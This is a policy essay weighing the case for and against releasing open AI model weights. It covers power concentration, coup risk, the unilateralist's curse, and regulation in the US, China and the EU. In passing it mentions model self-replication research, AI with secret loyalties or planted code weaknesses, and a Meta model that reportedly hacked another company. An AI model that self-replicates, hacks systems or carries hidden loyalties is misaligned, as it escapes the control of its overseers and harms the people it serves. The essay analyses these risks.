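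Later work gives both sides some support. Hossain and colleagues tested safeguards on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their own small models, so neither study needed the release of a very large model. But some dangerous behaviour appears only in stronger models. Zhou and Freeman's small models couldn't reliably complete the replication process that GLM-5.2 could, so studying the whole process requires a model like GLM-5.2.

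Cost probably explains part of the preference for small models. At $4 per chip-hour, the eight chips that GLM-5.2 needs cost $32 an hour, which many university groups could afford for a short experiment. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost $256 an hour at the same price, and retraining a model takes more chips than running it. Publishing the very largest models therefore helps only fairly well-funded research groups, unless someone else pays for the computing.

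Greenblatt's second reason for openness is public awareness. People who can use capable models themselves may take warnings about AI more seriously, and Greenblatt thinks this would also make it harder for a small group to seize power with AI. Early misuse would harm people, but it could alert governments before models became more dangerous. More speculatively, open models might slow the leading companies by reducing their revenue. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, wants to produce this effect by law.

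Open release also has drawbacks. Greenblatt writes that releasing the weights helps outsiders to advance AI, and may also help competitors by revealing how the developer achieved its latest advances.

### Are open models the immediate danger?

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, published on 24 November, argues that people worried about loss of control should concentrate on the leading laboratories. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models. The main danger, in this view, is recursive self-improvement, and current open-weight models can't start it because they aren't intelligent enough and can't work alone for long enough. Smaller laboratories couldn't use them to start it either, because AI research needs enormous computing power. The leading companies have both the computing power and internal models far ahead of anything open. danielms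 therefore wants governments to stop frontier development, which wouldn't require a ban on open weights.

The best evidence for this view comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is clear only when the comparison includes models that Anthropic hasn't released (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

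The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public.

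Faster AI research also doesn't have to lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is improving AI but doesn't expect this to cause a sudden takeoff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

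danielms is probably right that a leading laboratory would reach recursive self-improvement before anyone using an open-weight model. But the argument doesn't cover self-replication, which needs neither a frontier model nor the computing power to train one.

The claim that open models aren't capable enough may not hold for long, since they could match the public closed models of November 2026 in the first half of 2027. Matching Anthropic's internal models would take longer. Greenblatt thought open release would probably become bad once progress in AI methods accelerated 1.5-fold. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already above 1.5, although METR measured test scores rather than progress in methods.

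Measuring the lag in months can also mislead when progress speeds up. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind, and the leading closed developers then double their pace. If open-weight developers keep their old pace, they will be nine months behind after a year. If they double theirs too, the lag will fall to three months, even though the gap in ability will be as wide as before.

The computing-power argument should last longer, but it applies mainly to small groups. Large companies and governments can afford big data centres, and a strong open-weight model would save them the work of developing their own. A small group couldn't replace a big data centre with stolen home devices, which are far too slow to train a leading model.

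danielms's own remedy would also make open models more important. If governments stopped the leading laboratories, open-weight models could catch up within months. The companies that publish them would then be at the frontier, and the ban on further development would have to cover them too.

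## The case against stopping: power, competition and scrutiny

Critics of open release fear that too many people will control powerful AI. Many of its supporters fear that too few will, and think that ending open release would itself be unsafe. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. The most capable AI gives great power to whoever controls it.
2. If nobody publishes weights, a few companies and governments will control it.
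3. Some of them may abuse their power, or fail in a way that harms everyone who depends on them.
4. Open models would limit the damage, and no safer remedy would work as well.

If all four premises are true, stopping open release removes one danger of catastrophe by creating another.

Few people think developers should publish everything. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 report on open-sourcing highly capable models, has discussed the question at many workshops. In Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, she recalled that nearly everyone came to agree that somebody might one day build a system the public shouldn't be able to download, though they disagreed about when.

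### What control of AI could bring

A person who wants to seize a country usually needs thousands of others to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials, and any of them may refuse. AI systems could do much of that work without refusing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three dangers from AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into AI that other people use, and a few people could have sole access to the strongest AI capabilities.

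The evidence for this forecast is no firmer than the evidence that AI could help a novice start a pandemic. But the forecast complicates the idea of a capability threshold, because the models that would be most dangerous in a terrorist's hands may also give the most power to whoever keeps them closed.

A milder version of the premise doesn't involve a coup. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) compares AI with railways, oil and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy. A company that controls access to such a resource can decide who gets to build on it.

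### Control is already concentrated

Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new leading model in the billions of dollars. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of how people make and use open models, cites earlier work in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

These figures support the fear of concentration, but they also show that concentration can occur while anyone can download capable models. Open models do put some pressure on closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) points to a marketplace where usage shifts with the relative price and ability of open and closed models, which suggests that they compete.

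Competition of this sort has limits, and *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?* (Slater and Masiello, 2023) gives two examples from software. The open-source browser Firefox gave people a choice, but a few companies still dominate the browser market. Google publishes the code of its Android phone system but keeps significant control over its development.

### Abuse and failure so far

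Events in June 2026 gave supporters of open weights new evidence. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had planned to secretly make Claude Fable 5 perform worse for users who were trying to train competing models. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and promised to make any such measures visible. Konwinski objected that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. No developer could degrade a copy of a model that someone had already downloaded.

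The other event was the export order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and objected that this was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government dropped the export order after about three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

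The order showed that a government can take a closed model away from everyone who relies on it, on short notice and without publishing its reasons. Critics of open release would reply that they want governments to have this power, which would have been vital if Fable 5 had been helping people make weapons. Neither event came close to a catastrophe, and they show only that people who control a model sometimes act hastily or in their own interest, not that they would seize power.

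Closed companies can also fail to protect their models. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* describes a flaw that let outsiders recover the hidden reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That reasoning is useful for distillation. Researchers reported the flaw in May, and the companies did nothing. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has said that stopping states from stealing the company's weights would take "extreme" measures that seem incompatible with developing AI quickly. For anyone worried about who holds power, a secret theft by a hostile government could be worse than publication, which would also give the model to that government's opponents.

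### The July 2026 open letter

Many technology companies made this case jointly in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. Microsoft led the effort and 235 companies signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI signed late. Anthropic didn't sign, and Amodei responded three days later with a statement about the dangers.

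The signatories argue that open weights lower prices, give customers control of their own data and spread the gains from AI. They say closed models can be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They want the government to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

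Most of the signatories would gain financially if their advice were followed.

| Signatories | Examples | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Sales to everyone who runs a model |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI | Rent from customers who run open models |
| Open-weight developers | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to publish |
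| Buyers of AI | Uber, Spotify, DoorDash | Lower prices and a choice of supplier |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Cheaper models for the start-ups they fund |

Transformer reports that Nvidia executives expect the company's next open model to increase demand for its chips. OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed, risked little by signing the letter, because it doesn't ask them to publish anything. A few signatories, such as the non-profit EleutherAI, have less money at stake.

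The letter is a better argument against a general ban than against a capability threshold. Its signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release, and they name no ability that would be too dangerous to publish. They oppose only "premature" restrictions, which leaves room for later ones.

### Can outsiders check what they can't download?

The signatories also argue that openness allows more scrutiny, since anyone can study an open model but only the developer can fully examine a closed one. Brookings agrees, and AI Frontiers adds that auditors who have a model's weights can check it for hidden faults, such as a tendency to repeat foreign propaganda or to plant weaknesses in the code it writes. This is an important benefit if secret loyalties are a danger.

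Finding a fault doesn't mean anyone can fix it, though. Seger and colleagues point out that software bugs tend to be well defined, while a fault in an AI model may come from its training data or from something its developers don't understand.

Some scrutiny doesn't need the weights. In an interview with Filan (2023), Seger discussed KataGo, a program that plays Go. Researchers only had to play many games against it to find weak opponents that could reliably confuse it. Filan, whose colleagues did the work, replied that having a copy on their own computers made the games much easier to run. Seger thought that other forms of access could provide the vast majority of the benefit to safety research, since work on the largest models requires a well-funded institution anyway. For example, developers could let approved researchers download the weights or alter a hosted copy.

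The weakness of this alternative is that the developer chooses its own examiners. Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body, representing several interests, should decide who gets access. Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment show why this matters. Open release doesn't solve the problem either, because a company can publish one model and keep a stronger one private. Outsiders who study the published weights learn little about the private model.

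### How good must the evidence for restrictions be?

AI Frontiers argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if they can show that it poses an unacceptable risk and that a less burdensome measure would not deal with it. They should consider how likely and how severe the harm is, and how confident anyone can be in those estimates. Otherwise, speculation about disasters could leave workers and small businesses renting essential tools from a few companies, which the article calls "digital feudalism".

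AI Frontiers would still let governments require outside tests before release and a written account of the developer's decision. It would also restrict tools that have no plausible lawful use.

This is a sound rule for ordinary products, which companies can recall if evidence of harm appears later, but it works badly for published weights, which nobody can recall. Supporters of open release can answer that a seizure of power may be just as hard to undo. But their evidence for that danger is also speculative, so demanding confident evidence would weaken their own case too. The main difference is that a government can lift a restriction on weights after a year if the fears prove unfounded.

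### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the argument its most ambitious form in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. He doesn't believe a single superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can be good for everybody, because people want incompatible things, so he thinks safety should come from a balance of power. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the most dangerous course is for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

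The lawyer example works because a court case has two sides and a judge, which a pandemic doesn't have. A good model in every household wouldn't stop the virus. Zuckerberg proposes addressing biological risks by controlling physical materials, speeding up the approval of treatments, and changing course if harmful examples emerge, but by then the weights that contributed to the harm would already be public.

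Much of the essay is also about personal assistants that Meta would run, which is different from giving people the weights. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* objects that "access is not power" when one of the world's largest platforms supplies the assistant. Meta could withdraw the assistant, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta announced an open model, Muse Glimmer, the day the essay came out and promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. But Zuckerberg committed the company to releasing only "some" models.

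Meta's interests deserve as much attention as those of the letter's signatories. PPC Land noted that the essay never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for its computers. Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company (*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

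### Weights without computers

*Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) objected that companies often use "open" more as marketing than as a technical description. Seger and colleagues raised a related objection to the claim that open release "democratises" AI, which can mean wider participation in developing AI, using it, profiting from it or governing it. Publishing weights helps most with development and least with governance. Companies usually decide whether to publish without asking the public. Publishing may even strengthen the company, which can absorb outsiders' improvements into its products and hire people who already know its tools.

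Computing power is the biggest obstacle. Suppose a company has a million accelerators and its opponents can rent 6,400. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators to run one copy of Kimi K3. If each side's model needs that many, the company can run about 15,600 copies and its opponents 100. Stanley (2025), of the American Civil Liberties Union, therefore treats openness as only one of three factors that will decide whether language models spread or concentrate power. The others are how many people can train new models and how practical it is to run models on local hardware.

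Supporters of open release can reply that the company's opponents don't always need to match it. A hundred copies of a model could search public accounts for signs of corruption or help prepare a court case, though they would probably lose a contest to control computer networks. Some large organizations would also benefit from open weights. A European government or a large bank may have plenty of computers but no leading model of its own.

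The delay before open models catch up is a more serious problem. Zuckerberg acknowledges that a self-improving AI system might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. A company with 1% of the world's computers would then have slightly more effective computing power than everyone else combined (100 units against 99). Open models from six months earlier would do little to check it. Zuckerberg hopes that several laboratories will reach this stage at about the same time, but that depends on competition at the frontier, not on open weights.

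### Other protections against abuse

Decentralised and democratic access to AI is one of several available protections against concentrated power, so Chatham House went too far when it claimed that only such access can reduce the risk. Forethought recommends closer oversight of leading AI projects, rules for how governments themselves use AI, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Seger and colleagues add regulation, elected boards and citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of people studies a question and advises on it. Meta has given its board the power to approve safety criteria for releases, though Zuckerberg still controls the company.

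Governments could also guarantee access. Transformer reports that the American congressman Josh Gottheimer has introduced bills to give operators of critical infrastructure free use of the best models for hacking and defence. This would help a water company protect itself without giving the same model to criminals.

AI Frontiers calls a closed company's promises "parchment guarantees", because the company or a government can break them. A downloaded copy of a model would keep working even if they did. This objection is strongest where the government is the likely abuser, since it would also enforce the guarantee. In a country with independent courts and a free press, oversight is likely to prevent more abuse than open weights do, without giving anyone a model they could use to cause harm.

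Konwinski prefers a public research commons, with enough computing power for outside scientists to work at the frontier. He accepts that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but it could still train people who understand the most capable models and don't depend on those companies for a job.

### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offers a programme for people who distrust both concentrated power and unrestricted technology. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) summarises it as decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration, or d/acc. "Differential" means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Protective technologies include air filters, vaccines, tests that detect new germs, and secure software.

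Buterin argues that freedom is easier to preserve where defence is easy. An island protected by the sea can be open and trade with its neighbours, while people on an open plain have to conquer or be conquered. Good defences would make the world more like the island, so fewer people would want a powerful authority to protect them. He makes the same argument in response to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. According to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, Buterin has since proposed forcing companies to share technology so that power doesn't concentrate.

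The two parts of the programme can conflict. Publishing a general-purpose model speeds up both attack and defence, so it favours defence only if defenders gain more. Air filters and DNA screening protect people without requiring anyone to publish a leading model. Defensive acceleration therefore supports open release most clearly after such defences are in place. So far, little money is available for them. One start-up programme inspired by the idea, advertised by 80,000 Hours, has an option to invest $250,000 in each company, while a single leading model costs billions.

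### Three worlds compared

Three simplified worlds make the choice between these dangers easier to see. The first and third both have one closed leader, so the open models are the only difference between them.

| World | Who could stop an abuse of power? | Who could stop a terrorist? |
|---|---|---|
| One closed leader | Its staff, courts and governments, without a comparable model | The company, by refusing requests and closing accounts |
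| Five closed rivals | The same people, plus four companies with comparable models | Each company, but the terrorist needs only one to fail |
| One closed leader, with open models six months behind | The same people as with one leader, plus anyone with enough computers, using older models | The company for the newest abilities; for older ones, only the police, DNA suppliers and other outside defences |

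Suppose a closed company has a 95% chance of catching a terrorist who tries to misuse its model, leaving a 5% chance that the terrorist gets help. With five such companies that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 23%. With open models, the terrorist is certain to get whatever help a six-month-old model can give.

Suppose that each leading company has a 1% chance a year of trying to seize power, and ignore the courts and staff that might stop it, since they exist in all three worlds. With a single leader, the yearly risk of a successful seizure is 1%. With five companies, the chance of at least one attempt rises to 4.9%. But if each of the four rivals independently has a 50% chance of stopping an attempt, only one in 16 succeeds, and the yearly risk falls to about 0.3%. In the world with open models, their users would have to stop about 70% of the leader's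 attempts to keep the risk that low.

The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the rivals' independence. If there is more than about a 15% chance that something disables all four rivals at once, having five companies is more dangerous than having one. A government order like the one in June could disable the rivals if all five companies were in the same country and the government was helping the abuser, but it couldn't switch off open copies abroad.

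Five closed rivals in several countries therefore look safer than open models for an ability that could kill millions, provided they stay independent. For abilities that do limited harm, the benefit of having copies that no government or company can withdraw may justify the extra help to criminals. In December 2026 the world has both closed rivals and open models, and protection against biological misuse is already uneven. Transformer reports that SecureBio estimated Kimi K3 was 8.1 months behind the closed frontier in biology. Kimi K3 refused 26.9% of hazardous biology requests, while the best closed models refused over 90%.

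## Whether governments and developers could stop open release

According to the argument for stopping open release, developers must not publish models above some level of ability. Safety may require this even if nobody can bring it about, but the advice is useful only if someone can follow it. A single developer can follow it by withholding its model's weights. The danger, however, depends on what every capable developer does, and no developer controls the others. Stopping open release therefore requires either shared restraint among companies or governments that can compel it.

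### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish. Each tests its model carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even if every member means well. The table gives the chance that at least one developer publishes.

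| Developers with such a model | Each has a 1% chance of misjudging it | 5% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99.5% |

Real developers don't judge independently. If all ten rely on the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance of a release will be closer to 10% than to 65%. They can also share results, so that an optimist finds out why the others are worried.

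A vote would help much more. If at least six of the ten developers had to approve publication, the chance of releasing the dangerous model would fall to about 1 in 7,000. A safe model that each developer had a 90% chance of recognising as safe would still pass almost every time. Giving every developer a veto would be too strict, because at least one would block the safe model 65% of the time. However, it would be hard to get developers who lost a vote to obey it when they are competitors in rival countries.

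The calculation also assumes that developers publish a dangerous model only by mistake. But developers have commercial reasons to publish, which may affect how they interpret ambiguous test results.

### Why companies publish weights, and why they may stop

Open release can help a developer catch up with its competitors. A company with the second-best model gains attention by giving it away and loses little revenue, since customers who want the best model would have gone elsewhere. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes how other Chinese start-ups learned from DeepSeek's success that an open release can attract investors and staff. American export controls also leave these companies short of chips, so they struggle to serve users while training their next model. When customers run an open model on their own machines, the developer needs fewer chips to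 serve them.

Other companies publish weights to sell something else. Alibaba rents out cloud computers, and Webster suggests that people who build on its Qwen models may become customers. Nvidia benefits when anyone runs a large model, whoever made it.

These motives weaken as a company approaches the frontier, because training gets more expensive and the company has more paying customers to lose. Once the weights are public, a hosting firm can sell the same model without paying to train it. Moonshot limits this loss with licence conditions for large businesses. It also kept Kimi K3.1 Pro to its own paying users for 12 days before publishing it, but that is very little time to recover the cost of a leading model.

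Several developers known for open models have kept their best ones closed, at least for a time.

| Developer | Open releases | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 in 2019, gpt-oss in 2025 | Its flagship models since GPT-3 in 2020 |
| Meta | The Llama series | Muse Spark 1.2, until it keeps its promise of an open version |
| Alibaba | Most of the Qwen family | Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025 |
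| Mistral | Its first models in 2023, Mistral Large 4 in 2026 | The first Mistral Large in 2024 |

Mistral's case shows that a company can also move back towards openness. New publishers keep appearing. Xiaomi had the leading open-weight model in September 2026, and Amazon published its first in December. Commercial pressure may lead any one company to close its best model, but it does not guarantee that all of them will do so at the same time, or before their models become dangerous.

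### Do open weights slow investment?

In July 2026, shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Dean Ball argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Ball is a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes the claim.

Suppose a closed model costs $2 billion to train and earns $400 million a month until an open-weight model matches it and competition removes the profit. If the match comes after seven months, the company earns $2.8 billion and comes out $800 million ahead. If it comes after four, the company earns $1.6 billion and loses $400 million. A company that expected a loss might not train the model.

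In practice, the profit doesn't disappear when an open model catches up. Closed models had about 95% of revenue in the research cited earlier, although capable open models were available throughout. Customers also pay for reliability, support and the most recent few months of progress. The effect Ball describes is probably real but smaller than the example suggests, and nobody has measured it well.

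It is also unclear whether the effect would be bad. Someone who wants America to build powerful AI quickly will think so, but someone who fears loss of control may welcome it. If open developers depend on distilling closed models, slower progress at the frontier would eventually slow them too.

### American rules

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the export of advanced chips and some closed models' weights. The rule excluded weights that a developer had published, as *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

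On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The National Security Agency and two other agencies were to build a classified test to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Under its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

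Officials previewed the scheme to large AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* reported that it covered only closed models and did not restrict open models after release. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this left out the models that worried Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A voluntary American scheme might not have reached those companies anyway.

The exclusion soon looked temporary. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier level.

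The public still couldn't check whether it had done so. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had finalised the scheme in August without publishing it. The scheme was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and said it remained unclear, among other things, which models it covered.

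Secrecy is a particular problem for smaller open-weight developers. Stan (2026) objects in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. Compliance may also be expensive. Axios reported that during the review a company would have to store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. OpenAI can do this more easily than a start-up with 30 people.

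The government could also use export controls, which are a harsher tool. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence for foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, treating access to a model as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described both this treatment and the department's claim of authority over an AI model as novel. In principle, officials could try the same approach with an American company that was about to publish weights. They would have to act before publication, because export law generally doesn't cover material that anyone can already get. The company might challenge the order as a limit on free speech, though that argument is probably weaker for weights than for code that people write and read.

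The American government could therefore probably delay or block a particular domestic release if it were determined to, though the June order leaves the decision to the developer.

### Chinese rules

Chinese officials both support openness and demand control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", and also for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance these aims.

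Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger for a ban than open models becoming useful to dissidents. Some observers expect the latter, but Webster finds it unlikely because the state already checks the identity of people who go online and monitors the platforms where they could reach a large audience. Running the best models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

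Chinese officials began discussing limits in private in June. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026), citing Reuters, reported that officials might also restrict funding for AI start-ups.

A public proposal followed on 16 October. China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement with the science ministry, proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Companies could not export a banned technology at all and would need a licence for a restricted one. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) went through the draft list item by item. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

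- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on leading public tests at the time of export.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the second threshold. The third condition changes as the frontier advances, so a model could be restricted one year and unrestricted the next without becoming any less dangerous.

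The draft is lenient toward open release. Its controls don't cover weights that are already public or access through an app or API. A ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for new open-source releases, so in most cases a company could publish as soon as it had filed the paperwork. The spokesperson presented this as support for open-source AI.

The proposed rules on hacking are stricter. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. GLM-5.3 is already public, but that won't exempt its successor. A strong general-purpose model can both write malicious code and find flaws, so the restrictions on it would depend on how officials classify it. If they put it in the banned category, an automatic licence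 presumably wouldn't be available.

One part of the plan took effect immediately. Until the list is final, companies must register before exporting anything on it. The form asks for the recipient, the destination country and the expected price, questions that don't suit a file anyone in the world can download for free. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies had completed their registration for open release, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. MiniMax confirmed its own registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The public comment period closed on 15 November, eleven days after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro.

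So far the Chinese measures have slowed open release very little, but officials now hear about major releases beforehand and have a list they can tighten. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interpreted the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply, although it wasn't doing so yet.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents for regulators, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are excused from the first two duties, unless the model is among the most capable.

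The exemption doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Chinese figure. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The developer can dispute the classification.

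Training computation is a rough guide to ability. A model's training computation is about six times the number of parameters active at each step multiplied by the number of training tokens. A mixture-of-experts model might have 2 trillion parameters but use only 50 billion at each step. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold, even though the model's size alone would make it restricted in China.

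The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Withdrawing an open-weight model could stop businesses from offering it, but it wouldn't remove private copies. The threat of a fine could still make a developer more careful before release, especially one with customers in Europe.

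| Place | Which models | What a developer must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Those that a classified test identifies; coverage of open models unclear | Nothing under the June order, which is voluntary |
| China (draft) | Very large models, or those in the global top ten | Register now; later, obtain a mostly automatic licence |
| European Union | Those presumed or designated to have systemic risk | Test the model, reduce serious risks and notify the Commission |

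None of these rules bans publishing the weights of all models above a certain level of ability. But the American and Chinese governments together have authority over nearly all the companies that make the strongest open-weight models, and they could probably stop releases temporarily if both wanted to.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei set out a policy for open weights in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, after reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open models. He opposes such a ban, denies that Anthropic ever asked for one, and calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good.

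Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the world's most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are published, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to an army. His second fear is misuse and poor alignment, where open weights may well be riskier than closed ones. But banning American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't stop criminals from using them.

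Amodei therefore proposes three other measures. The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. The second is to prevent large-scale distillation of American models. He thinks distillation has brought Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier with far fewer chips than they would otherwise need. The third is to require tests covering hacking, biology and alignment before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He wants to use the results to find out whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can make them safer.

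He accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might agree because AI-assisted biological weapons threaten it too. The two governments have made a little progress in this direction. In September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The most common objection is that the policy would help Anthropic, because limits on chips and distillation would weaken the Chinese companies that sell models with similar abilities for much less. Amodei replies that a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition, and that this was never his goal. His opposition to a ban is some evidence for this, but the anti-distillation measure directly protects Anthropic's product. The testing proposal is less self-serving because it would apply to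 Anthropic's models too.

Amodei also doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails the mandatory tests. The developer of a closed model could add filters and try again. But if a model is dangerous once someone removes its refusals, a developer who wants to release the weights may only be able to weaken the model or keep it closed. Mandatory testing with a strict pass mark would then amount to a ban on open release above a certain level of ability. A ban may be the right policy, but supporters of such testing should make the case for it as a ban.

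The first and third measures also conflict, because the United States would be asking China to cooperate on testing while trying to hold back China's AI industry. The chip controls may encourage open release, if Webster is right that Chinese companies publish partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. But fewer chips should also make the models they publish weaker. Which effect is larger probably depends on how well the controls work.

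By late 2026 American policy had moved further on the first two measures than on the third. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reported in November that the Commerce Department had introduced a new rule and that American AI companies were clamping down on methods Chinese developers had long relied on. Testing in the United States was still voluntary.

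### Stolen and leaked weights

A rule about release binds only the people who own a model. A thief, an employee or a trusted partner can still publish the weights without permission. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of the first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

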